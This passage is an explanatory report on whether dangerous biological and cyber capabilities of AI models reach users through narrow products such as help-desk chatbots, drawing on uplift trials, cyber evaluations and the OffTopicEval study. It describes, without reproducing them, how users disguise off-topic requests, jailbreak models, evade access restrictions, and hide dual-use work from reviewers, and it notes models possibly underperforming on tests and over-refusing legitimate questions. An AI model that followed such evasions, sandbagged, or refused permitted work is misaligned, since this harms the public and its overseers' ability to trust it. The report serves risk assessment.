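# How an AI model's hazardous capabilities carry over into the products built on it

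## What does it mean for a hazard to pass through a product?

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that can do many kinds of work, such as summarising documents, answering questions about chemistry or writing software. A few companies train the leading models, and many other organisations build products on them. The *model developer* trains a model and offers it to others, and the *product builder* makes and runs an application on it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that designs its own customer service chatbot and runs it on another company's model.

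Some models can also help with things that almost no product is built to do, such as developing biological weapons or breaking into computer systems. A *pass-through hazard* is a dangerous capability of a model that users of a product can still reach, whatever the product is for. On one view, an airline's help desk has such a hazard as soon as it runs on a capable enough model. On the opposing view, the instructions and filters around the model keep it to flights and luggage so well that users can't reach the dangerous capability in practice. Deciding between these views requires knowing what a product adds to a model and what it leaves unchanged.

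### What a product adds to a model

A model's weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection in its neural network. Training adjusts them, first over weeks or months on billions or trillions of examples and then in a shorter stage of refinement. Bengio and colleagues stress that a network spreads what it has learned across its many neurons, which makes it hard for researchers to tell which part produces which behaviour. Knowledge of virology is therefore not stored in a separate file that an engineer could leave out of the airline's copy.

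GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. The *application wrapper* is everything that a product builder puts around a model. *Before building with Claude*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, contains a complete wrapper for an invented car insurer. A *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives before the customer writes anything, gives the assistant a name and a role. More text provides the insurer's policies and opening hours, five sample conversations and five rules, one of which forbids any mention of competitors. When a company has too many documents to include every time, its software can search them and add only the passages relevant to the current question. The insurer also gives the model a tool for price quotes. The model produces a request containing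 the car's make, model, year and mileage and the driver's age, and the insurer's own code calculates the price.

| Part | What it does | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Turn incoming text into a reply | Model developer |
| System prompt | Sets role, tone and limits | Product builder |
| Retrieved documents | Supply facts such as refund rules | Product builder |
| Tools | Look things up or act when the model requests it | Product builder |
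| Filters | Check text on its way in or out | Product builder, model developer or both |
| Message | Asks for something | User |

The first row changes for an *open-weight model*, whose developer publishes the weights so that anyone can run and alter them. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) describes misuse of such models as beyond the original developer's control. Some developers attach policies prohibiting certain uses, but permissive open-source licences, which grant broad rights to use and modify a model, leave little legal room for such restrictions.

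### One message on its way through

Suppose a passenger writes to an airline's help desk to ask for a refund on a cancelled flight. The airline's software may first run the message through a filter for abuse. It then searches the airline's documents for the refund rules and combines the system prompt, those rules, a description of the available tools, the conversation so far and the new message into one long text. It sends this text to the model, which usually runs on its developer's servers. If the model responds with a request to look up the booking, the airline's software does so, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. A second filter may check the final answer before the passenger sees it.

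All of these steps work on text and leave the model's weights unchanged. The same weights also serve the developer's other customers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) describes prompting in general as a way to adapt a model to a task without changing its parameters, another word for weights. The builder's text and the user's text are not firmly separated either. In its guide, Anthropic recommends placing most of the insurer's instructions in the same slot as the customer's first message, because Claude works best that way.

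If the passenger asks for a computer program instead of a refund, the request reaches the model by the same route. The system prompt makes a polite deflection likely, but the model can still write programs as well as it could before the airline rented it. Anthropic's guide covers such *out-of-scope requests*, which are requests outside the product's purpose, whether harmful or harmless. In its car insurance example, the assistant should steer the customer back to insurance. The guide also gives builders a target that 19 answers in 20 should deal with car insurance or with whatever the customer asked about. This is a target for ordinary service quality. It allows one stray answer in 20 and, read literally, would count a good reply to an off-topic question as a success.

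### One model behind three products

Suppose the same model runs the airline's help desk, a biology tutor for university students and a coding assistant for professional programmers, and that it has some ability to help with both biological and cyber attacks. Both hazards are far from the help desk's purpose. The biological hazard is close to the tutor's purpose, and the cyber hazard is close to the coding assistant's, because programmers legitimately ask it to find security flaws so they can fix them.

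The distance between a product's purpose and the dangerous material determines how much useful work a restriction would block. The airline can limit its assistant to travel and lose almost no business, but the tutor has to discuss viruses. Users of the tutor and the coding assistant can therefore clearly get near the dangerous material, and the difficulty is telling a student's question from an attacker's. The help desk is the real test of the pass-through claim because it has no reason to go near that material.

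A wrapper can also add to a hazard. According to *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), further training, tools and *scaffolding* (software that lets a model plan and act over many steps) can raise a model's capability considerably for a fraction of the model's development cost. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built scaffolding that let models carry out complex attack sequences they had previously failed to complete. A coding assistant that can run programs may therefore be more dangerous than the bare model, but an airline's booking tool probably adds nothing to the hazard.

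### The argument in four premises

The case for treating every product on a hazardous model as hazardous runs as follows.

1. The dangerous capability lies in the model's weights.
2. The application wrapper does not alter the weights.
3. A product that takes in free text and gives out free text leaves some path from its users to the capability.
4. The harm depends on what the product delivers to a user, and not on what the product is for.

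Therefore the product carries the hazard, however remote its purpose.

Premise 1 is empirical. Testing it requires measuring a model's *uplift*, which is how much the model adds to what a person could already do with other available means. Bengio and colleagues judge current methods for measuring capabilities unreliable, so the premise may be hard to settle for a particular model. The premise is also incomplete where tools and scaffolding supply part of the capability.

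Premise 2 is an engineering claim that a builder can check. It holds for prompts, documents, tools and filters, since these leave the model's weights unchanged. It fails if the builder has fine-tuned the model (trained it further), because fine-tuning changes the weights. What fine-tuning removes from the model is a separate empirical question.

Most of the dispute is about premise 3, which is also empirical. The premise is true whether "some path" means a plain question that anyone might type or weeks of work by an expert. It also does not cover a product that can return only a flight number or one of six fixed replies.

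Public reports show that limits on which topics a product's chatbot will discuss can fail. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* recounts that in March 2026 people discovered that the ordering assistant of the restaurant chain Chipotle would answer complex coding questions and write new programs. In *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild*, Kevin McLaughlin and Aaron Holmes of The Information described a chatbot on the clothing company Gap's website that answered questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany. The website assistant of the search company Glean recommended two to three bottles of vodka for a party of about twenty, and the website assistant of AutoRabit, which sells tools for managing software code, gave advice on psilocybin doses. The trade site CX Foundation (2026) reported that users have also gotten off-topic help from Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus.

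None of these answers would help anyone attack a city or a power grid. Developers specifically train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so getting a shop's chatbot to help plan a party bypasses the shop's rules without testing the developer's. The Chipotle case is even weaker evidence about the strongest models, because Gizmodo describes the assistant as running on Amelia, conversation software from the company IPSoft, and names no leading model. Chipotle also quickly changed its product to stop outsiders from reusing it in their own programs, which suggests that a builder can limit this kind of access once it knows about it. The cases support premise 3 for harmless requests but only make it plausible for dangerous ones.

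Premise 4 is mostly conceptual. Working instructions for a weapon are equally useful whether they come from a luggage help desk or a cell biology assistant. But a product's purpose can affect how likely misuse is, through the people it attracts and the checks its builder runs. The conclusion is therefore that a hazard is present, and its size remains an open question. An attacker who could get the same answer from the developer's own chatbot gains something from the help desk only if it is cheaper, more anonymous or less well guarded.

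### The inheritance claim of 2021

The idea behind the first two premises goes back to the Stanford report by Bommasani and colleagues. They introduced the term *foundation model* for a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Almost all the best language systems of the time were adaptations of a handful of such models, and the researchers warned that "any flaws in the model are blindly inherited by all adapted models".

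The report used "flaws" mainly to mean social biases. It also included security weaknesses, such as the effects of malicious examples that an attacker has slipped into the training data, and called the shared model a single point of failure. Its chapter on misuse covered disinformation and harassment, not weapons. The report came closest to describing a pass-through hazard in its discussion of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. CLIP's published documentation placed facial recognition outside the model's intended scope, but the model had learned detailed facial features in training, and others could use it for facial recognition.

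Customers pay for a coding assistant's skill at finding software flaws, so its developer may not want to remove all of that skill. This makes the hazard harder to remove than a flaw like bias, which is a defect in any product. The way hazards pass into products has also changed. In 2021, adapting a model often meant training it further, so what a product inherited depended on what survived the change to the weights. A product that sends prompts to a rented model runs the same weights, so it inherits the model's hazards almost by definition.

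The Stanford group wrote that a model capable of toxic output "might be tolerable if appropriate precautions are taken downstream", and called the extra logic in each application crucial for reducing harm. They also noted that if a developer makes the shared model more secure, every product built on it benefits, much as programs benefit from a secure operating system. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues repeated the warning that a fault in one model could spread to all the applications that depend on it. By then, products in healthcare, finance and education already relied on a small number of models.

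### Capability, willingness and access

A person gets dangerous help from a product only if the model is able to give it, the model complies with the request, and the product lets both the request and the response through. People arguing about pass-through hazards often mistake evidence about one of these conditions for evidence about another.

A model's capabilities are in its weights, so they are the same in all three imagined products. "Willingness" is a figure of speech for how often a model complies with a given kind of request. Bengio and colleagues use the term "propensities" and distinguish them from capabilities. The developer shapes willingness through training, and the wrapper then changes it. For example, a system prompt that asks for thorough answers on microbiology may make the tutor's model more likely to go into detail than the airline's.

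Model developers try to make some refusals impossible for any wrapper to override. Anthropic's constitution for Claude names three parties whose instructions count, namely Anthropic, the "operators" who build on its models, and the end users. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains a similar ranking, in which product builders are called "developers". Hard rules that neither builders nor users can override are at the top, including rules against contributing to catastrophic risks. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) tells the model to obey builders and users except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a safe form of answer. These documents state intentions, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully follow the Spec, partly because no training can cover every situation that arises in use. It adds that a model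 rarely has information about what its answer is for or what safeguards exist outside it. The model behind the help desk therefore cannot rely on the airline to catch a mistake.

Access covers whatever stands between the person and the model: a login, a limit on messages, the airline's filters, and any *safety classifier*, a separate AI system that blocks requests and answers it classifies as dangerous. A *jailbreak*, an input that makes a model or its safeguards allow what their makers wanted them to refuse, changes willingness or access but not capability. Likewise, a refusal doesn't show that a model lacks the knowledge to answer.

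### Hazards and ordinary faults

If the help desk promises a refund that the airline does not owe, the product has a fault of its own. Anthropic's guide warns builders about several such faults, including invented facts, commitments the company never authorised and disclosure of personal data. These faults turn up in normal use, and the builder can look for them by testing the product against its *application specification*, the statement of what it is for and how it must behave.

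The two problems differ in whether the answer is accurate. Better documents or a better model will tend to fix a wrong refund answer. Dangerous help with a pathogen does harm because it is accurate, so improving the model can make matters worse. The user's intention differs too. Bommasani and colleagues defined misuse as deliberately using a model's normal abilities to cause harm, and distinguished it from attacks on a system's weaknesses. By that definition, an attacker who asks the coding assistant for help is misusing it. At the help desk, the same person must also get past the airline's limits on topic, so the attempt is partly a security breach.

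The two problems call for different testers. An airline can check answers about refunds because it wrote the refund rules, but it is unlikely to employ anyone who could tell whether an answer about a pathogen is dangerous. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) proposes a method for testing the safety of individual applications. It presents these tests as a complement to the model developer's own evaluations and warns that they could shift the burden away from the developer.

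## How much do current models help with biological and cyber attacks?

A product such as an airline's help desk can help with an attack only if the model it is built on can. There is now strong evidence that leading models can help with cyber attacks. In biology, how much they help depends on the user and the kind of work. Novices gain a great deal on problems they can solve at a computer, but the largest trial in a physical laboratory found a small and uncertain benefit.

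### How researchers measure uplift

The cheapest method is a knowledge test, in which researchers compare a model's answers to hard questions with those of human specialists. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, covers practical problems in virology experiments. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, says that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions from their own specialties. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives OpenAI's November 2026 model a score of about 61% on the same test, against 21.6% for experts. That was only about three points better than GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and the newer model did worse on two other biology tests. SecureBio ran the test with the biology safety classifiers off and left out any questions the model refused, so the score measures the model's capability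 rather than the help a customer could get.

Specialists write these questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong. According to *BioTIER* (2026), LAB-Bench, another common biology test, measures how useful a model is in research as well as how risky it is. Scores can also be too low. The biology assessment in Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) partly examines whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms on them.

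Other tests give the model research tasks. SecureBio had GPT-6.2 Astra rebuild published AI tools for biology from the papers describing them, and a version without biological safeguards beat the published results on some tasks. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes more such tests from OpenAI's safety report on the model. In one, devised by OpenAI, the model predicts the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments by seven academics. Another, from Sequitur Research, measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out alone, using harmless organisms. These tests are closer to real research, but they still don't include a person using the model.

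Controlled trials directly measure uplift, or how much a model helps the person using it. Researchers give some participants a model, withhold it from others and compare the results. These trials are slow, and newer models are usually on sale by the time the results appear. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running a trial every six months.

The result also depends on what the comparison group can use, which in most trials is the internet. Reflection instead compared its Beam model with an existing model, Kimi K3, to find out what releasing Beam would add. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices only wrote plans, and Reflection acknowledges that the results are not statistically significant. The comparison is still useful because a model can help much more than a search engine but no more than competing models.

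### Novices at a computer and in a laboratory

Two trials from February 2026 gave novices the leading models of mid-2025. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices worked on biology problems on a computer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), novices carried out laboratory tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence.

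| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 novices | 153 novices |
| Time | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| Comparison group | Internet without AI | Internet without AI |
| Main result | 4.16 times as accurate with AI | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |

In the computer trial, novices with AI also outscored experts without it on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them, so participants were not making full use of the models' abilities. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

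Only ten people, none with a science background, took the trial's written and multiple-choice tests. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and a few participants found some of the questions online. These weaknesses make the exact figure of 4.16 doubtful, but they are unlikely to account for the whole gap.

The laboratory study did not detect a benefit from AI, but only nine people finished the core tasks, four of the 77 with AI and five of the 76 without it. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. They calculated that, with so few successes, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

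The group with AI made more partial progress. On the task of growing cells, 68.8% of them succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74, a modest loss, to 2.62. That range makes a fourfold gain like the one at the computer unlikely.

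### Is the information already public, and are the hard steps physical?

Sceptics of biological uplift argue that textbooks, papers and videos already contain what a model would tell an attacker. They also argue that the real obstacle is *tacit knowledge*, the practical know-how that people gain from experience and find hard to put into words.

The internet-only groups test the first argument well because they had the public information. In the computer-based tasks, they did far worse than the people with a model, which means that finding and correctly applying public information was an obstacle and that models reduced it. In the laboratory, they finished the core tasks about as often as the people with a model, as the sceptics would expect. Participants in both laboratory groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

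In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) dispute the second argument. They object that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. A novice can learn to measure out liquids or follow a written procedure in weeks or months, while diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They maintain that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills.

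The laboratory trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet-only novices learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. But very few novices in either group completed the whole core sequence, even though the researchers had supplied an equipped laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

A later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), suggests that bad advice caused some of these failures. It examined participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks for a DNA assembly task. In the original coding, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials and only 12 had succeeded, which pointed to a lack of manual skill. The notebooks showed that only 29 had gone on to use materials and a method that could have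 worked. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about double the 21% implied by the original coding. The higher figure may overstate the laboratory skill of novices in general, since the people who planned correctly may also have been the most able in the laboratory. But many participants failed at a planning step that they could have done entirely on a computer.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. A repeat of the trial would therefore probably show more uplift, but we can only guess how much more until someone runs it. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials with more capable models.

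Automation could weaken the physical barrier too. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn plain-language requests into DNA experiments and run the equipment. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some breakdowns. The demonstrations did not involve manipulating cells, and Turner points out that they do not show that a novice could do dangerous work.

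Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give significant help with known chemical or biological weapons to people with basic technical training, according to MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the company's risk assessment for Claude Mythos 5.1. The laboratory data don't support a position this strong, but it is consistent with the results of computer-based tests and with how much models have improved since those studies.

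Current models, then, very probably help novices with understanding and planning, but uplift in the laboratory remains unproven. The risk of an attack may also rise by less than the uplift. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the laboratory trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Forecasters had overestimated how many participants would succeed in the original trial, so this estimate is a rough guide at best.

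### What trained scientists gain

A trained biologist already has the hands-on skills and is better able to catch a model's mistakes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, concludes that scientists working in their own specialty mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, while those in neighbouring fields can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Filling gaps may matter more for safety, because a model could give a competent scientist the one piece of expertise a project lacks.

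According to MCNAIR, Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1 focused on whether the model could replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed up their work. The newest automated test for this that MCNAIR knows of dates from May 2026 and so predates Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), says that older models, such as Claude Opus 4 from 2025, were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It adds that Anthropic can no longer give that assurance for its current models, because the evidence has become uncertain. GovAI wants researchers to start piloting trials of expert uplift now, because they will be much harder to design than novice trials.

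Anthropic's report also gives a rare look at how scientists use these models outside tests. It describes five cases of research that could be used for medicine or weapons. In all five, users got around Anthropic's restrictions on access from certain countries.

- Anthropic's safety classifier blocked a grant application for research on the chikungunya virus that could have made it more dangerous. The work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists, whose operator sent refused questions to other companies' models.
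- A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on stronger models confined this work to two weak ones, and Anthropic judged that they gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design.
- A customer of a reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. It took about an hour. The classifiers let it through because the project aimed to weaken a virus.
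- A scientist in a state-supported programme built a catalogue of animal venoms and a system for designing new molecules from it. The stated goal was new medicines, including painkillers, but some of the targets were paralytic.
- Another scientist redesigned toxins on a computer for a national programme and told Claude to keep their descriptions vague in progress reports.

Anthropic does not assert that any of these scientists intended harm, and it does not regard the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. It could not establish what the scientists would have achieved without Claude, so its statements about how much Claude helped are estimates without a comparison group. It also withheld the countries and institutions involved, which makes its account difficult for outsiders to check. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35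 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

The cases do show demand for these models among experts. Working virologists took considerable trouble to use them, and two of the five cases involved a service that someone else had built on top of Claude. How much the models help experts is still unknown, but it is reasonable to treat the strongest ones as hazardous in expert hands as a precaution.

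### Cyber attacks

A cyber attack has no laboratory stage, so a model with suitable tools can carry out much of it by itself. Tests of a model working alone are therefore more informative for cyber attacks than for biological ones.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses two kinds of cyber test. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model must break into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. In longer simulations, it must work its way through a whole network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, as a step up from earlier ones. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, it solved 73% of the expert-level challenges and was the first model to take over a simulated corporate network from start to finish, completing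 the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts.

A month later, AISI tested a newer version, which took over the same network in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The simulated networks in the first evaluation had no active defenders or security monitoring, so its results are weak evidence of how a model would perform against well-guarded targets.

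Later models have gone further. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 matches or exceeds Mythos 5 across the company's internal cyber tests and substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 could find security flaws and parts of the code needed to exploit them, but it did not reach Critical, the company's highest risk level. GPT-6 Astra reached that level in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

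Criminals and spies already use weaker models. In the cyber cases it reported in September, Anthropic found malicious use of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but not of Fable or Mythos. A suspected Russian espionage operator used AI to run much of a campaign against more than 20 organisations. In another case, attackers went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic concludes that individuals now run campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. This is the company's own assessment of attackers it caught, and nobody can observe how they would have done without AI.

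The tests and cases together make it very likely that current models help skilled attackers work substantially faster and at larger scale. The evidence also points to uplift for novices, but it is weaker because it comes from Anthropic's investigations rather than from trials comparing novices with and without AI. Much of the danger also depends on tools. OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra assumes "the right tools and access", which an airline's help desk doesn't provide. A user who got past the help desk's limits could get advice or code from the model, but would have to carry out the attack somewhere else.

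## Does confining a model to a narrow task put its other capabilities out of reach?

Developers usually confine a model to a narrow task, such as answering a help desk's questions about flights and luggage, by writing the limit into the system prompt. In tests on the leading models of 2025, such limits stopped at least 95% of plainly off-topic questions. They were less reliable when off-topic questions were disguised as part of the task, and most open-weight models answered the majority of those. Anyone seeking dangerous help must also get past the model's trained refusals. If they do so with a jailbreak, the most capable models keep nearly all of their ability to answer questions, though they may lose more of their ability on long tasks.

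### A test of 21 narrow assistants

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) measured how well a system prompt keeps a model to its job. The researchers wrote prompts for 21 assistants, including ones for bank customers, medical appointments and human resources questions. Each prompt set out what the assistant should do and what it must refuse, with examples of both. It also gave a standard reply to out-of-scope requests and rules for resisting attempts to override the instructions. The researchers tested 20 open-weight models in these roles.

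Each assistant received 50 legitimate questions, which three people had checked, and 3,351 off-topic ones from a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Lei and colleagues then rewrote every exam question for each assistant so that it looked like part of the assistant's job but still had the same answer. The table gives the English results for three of the open-weight models and four closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private.

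| Model | Legitimate questions answered | Direct off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 235B (open) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 70B (open) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Mistral 24B (open) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
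| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |

The paper's introduction gives average failure rates of 12.24% on direct questions and 70.72% on disguised ones, based on only three large models, Llama-3.3 70B, Qwen-3 235B and Gemma-3 27B. The second figure is really the drop in their average refusal rate, from 87.76% on direct questions to 17.04% on disguised ones, so the models missed about 83% of the disguised questions. In English, the 12 open-weight models in the paper's main comparison missed an average of about 30% of direct questions and 74% of disguised ones.

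Qwen-3 and Llama-3.3 answered almost every legitimate question but failed to refuse most of the disguised ones. Mistral refused far more of the disguised questions, but it also refused more than a quarter of the legitimate ones. An airline could hardly accept that, since passengers with ordinary questions about refunds would go unanswered. Refusing legitimate questions doesn't guarantee protection either, since Gemma-3 27B answered about as few of them as Mistral but refused only 18.2% of the disguised ones.

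Lei and colleagues combine these results into a single score, the harmonic mean of A, the share of legitimate questions answered, and R, the average of the two refusal rates. This score, 2AR/(A + R), is low if either number is low. Mistral scores 79.96 and Qwen-3 scores 77.77, which are close even though one model refuses many customers and the other misses most disguised questions, so a builder would need to look at the separate rates.

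Results also vary between assistants. Llama-3.3 refused 68.9% of disguised questions as the human resources assistant, compared with an average of 4.2% across all 21 roles. Lei and colleagues also tested models in the human resources role after they had answered one disguised question. Llama-3.3's refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 53.0% for direct questions and from 68.9% to 2.8% for disguised ones. Mistral still refused nearly all direct questions, but its refusal rate for disguised ones fell from 92.9% to 29.2%. A limit that holds for single questions may therefore fail later in a conversation.

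Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 did well on all three measures, which is good evidence that a system prompt can keep a strong model to its task when users ask this kind of question. Cheaper models from the same companies did worse. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered most direct questions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused only 37.3% of disguised ones. A builder may choose a cheaper model for a simple help desk, although such a model is usually less capable of dangerous work.

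Even in the best results, some questions outside a model's role get through. Claude Opus 4.1 missed about one disguised question in 21. If each rewording of a request independently had that same chance of getting through, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed more often than not. Lei and colleagues also got ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer a coding question outside their assigned role by disguising it further, but withheld the details. They consider a high score necessary but not sufficient for a safe assistant. The published scores cover models only up to 2025, so the leading models of 2026 may be better at keeping to a role.

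### How much better instructions help

Lei and colleagues tried adding a reminder after each user message. In one version, they told the model to refer back to its system prompt before answering, and in another, they told it to restate the user's question in its simplest form.

The first reminder, a single sentence, raised Llama-3.3's refusals of disguised questions from 4.2% to 85.4%, while the model still answered 98.3% of legitimate ones. Refusals by Qwen-3 30B, a smaller relative of the model in the table, rose from 24.0% to 96.8%, and its answers to legitimate questions also increased slightly. These gains suggest that the models could recognise off-topic requests but often gave the system prompt too little weight.

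The same reminder cut the share of legitimate questions that Gemma-3 27B answered from 73.7% to 37.1%, and the share that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered from 96.7% to 56.6%. With either version, GPT-5 gained only about ten points on disguised questions and still missed about a quarter of them. A builder would have to test a reminder on the particular model and product. The tests also used existing disguised questions, so the gains may shrink against users who adapt to the reminder.

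Many builders write much weaker prompts than the ones in this test. *Beyond Jailbreak* (Zhang, Cui et al., 2025) examined the public prompts of 11,176 applications on platforms where people publish their own assistants, and found that 43.41% placed no limit on what the assistant could do. The paper's controlled experiments showed that clear limits significantly reduce abuse. It describes the programmer's role as changing from building each function of a product to restricting functions the model already has.

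### Commercial assistants outside their purpose

In January 2024, a chatbot that the parcel company DPD used for delivery questions wrote a customer a poem about its own failings and called DPD the worst delivery firm in the world (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings*). The episode embarrassed the company but harmed nobody. It showed that a chatbot deployed for delivery questions could still write poetry.

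In early 2025, the Chinese social media app Rednote added an AI translation feature for Americans arriving from TikTok. Zhang and colleagues report that users got past its limits and had it do other tasks. A topic filter would be of little use here, because a translation feature has to accept text on any subject.

In a more recent example, the trade publication CIO.com reports in *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026) that it reproduced examples from social media in which Amazon's customer service bot wrote a short program or gave a full recipe for spaghetti bolognese. Amazon says that its shopping assistant Rufus, which it renamed Alexa for Shopping in May 2026, uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet as well as Amazon's own models. The security company Tenable tested Rufus and reports in *Amazon Rufus AI* that people could use it to find potentially dangerous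 content. Finding such content on a shopping site is closer to a hazard than getting a recipe, but it is still far less serious than getting expert help with an attack.

Chipotle told CIO.com that someone had faked the viral post and that its ordering bot, Pepper, does not use generative AI and cannot write code. CIO.com could not confirm the original example. Chipotle's denial is hard to reconcile with Gizmodo's account, so the Amazon case is safer to rely on.

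It is also unclear how much these bots appeal to people who want to use them for other tasks. Justin St-Maurice of Info-Tech Research Group told CIO.com that a free ChatGPT account would serve such people better. Nik Kale, a member of the Coalition for Secure AI, replied that company bots often have no usage limits and run more capable models than free services do. Both were talking about people who want free computing, not attackers.

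### What a product's context does to refusals of harmful requests

A product's instructions can strengthen or weaken the refusals that the developer trained into the model. An older test, *SAGE* (Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues, 2025), suggests that a narrow role makes a model safer. *SAGE* used simulated users to try to draw harmful content (sexual content, misinformation or violence) from seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 2, in 6,300 conversations. The models produced something harmful in 11.0% of conversations as a plain chatbot, 6.3% as a medical assistant and 3.6% as a financial assistant. Jindal and colleagues suggest that the specialists did better because they stayed focused on their subject. But they also wrote separate opening requests for each role, so some of the difference may come from the requests. Across all roles, the failure rate rose from 5.7% in conversations of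 up to five turns to 7.9% in those of up to seven.

Other narrow tasks have the opposite effect. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares how often models refuse harmful requests when they answer questions about an image and when they only point out something in it. Every model refused substantially less often when pointing, for every kind of harm in the test. This may be because developers have trained refusals mainly in conversation, and that training carries over poorly to an unusual task. However, fewer refusals do not necessarily mean more harm, because a location in a picture usually conveys less than a paragraph of advice.

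Instructions intended to improve safety can also backfire. *Enmo Safety* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex with and without a set of protective instructions. With the instructions, the success rate of attacks hidden in outside material fell from 18.0% to 10.0%. But there were small increases in the success rate of plain harmful requests, from 0.0% to 3.3%, and in the share of harmful multi-step tasks the model completed, from 4.2% to 8.3%. The paper's early results had already pointed to permissive clauses as a problem.

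*RefusalBench* (2026), which tested 19 models on biology requests, told each model that it was a helpful computational biology research assistant. It left out a statement that the model had deep expertise in protein engineering and biosafety, out of concern that this would make the models more permissive, but it did not measure the effect. A company selling a biology tutor might include such a statement to get better answers, and might also make the tutor more permissive.

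*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports that system prompts change a model's overall tendency to refuse (response bias) more than its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones (discriminability). A prompt that mostly changes response bias makes the model refuse more requests of both kinds. That would matter little to the airline but would make the biology tutor much less useful.

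*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) describes a similar trade-off. It tested the effect of instructing models to consider the potential harm of everything in a long text before responding. The instruction made all three models safer, but it did not reliably solve the problem, and its effect on legitimate requests varied by model.

### How much ability survives a jailbreak

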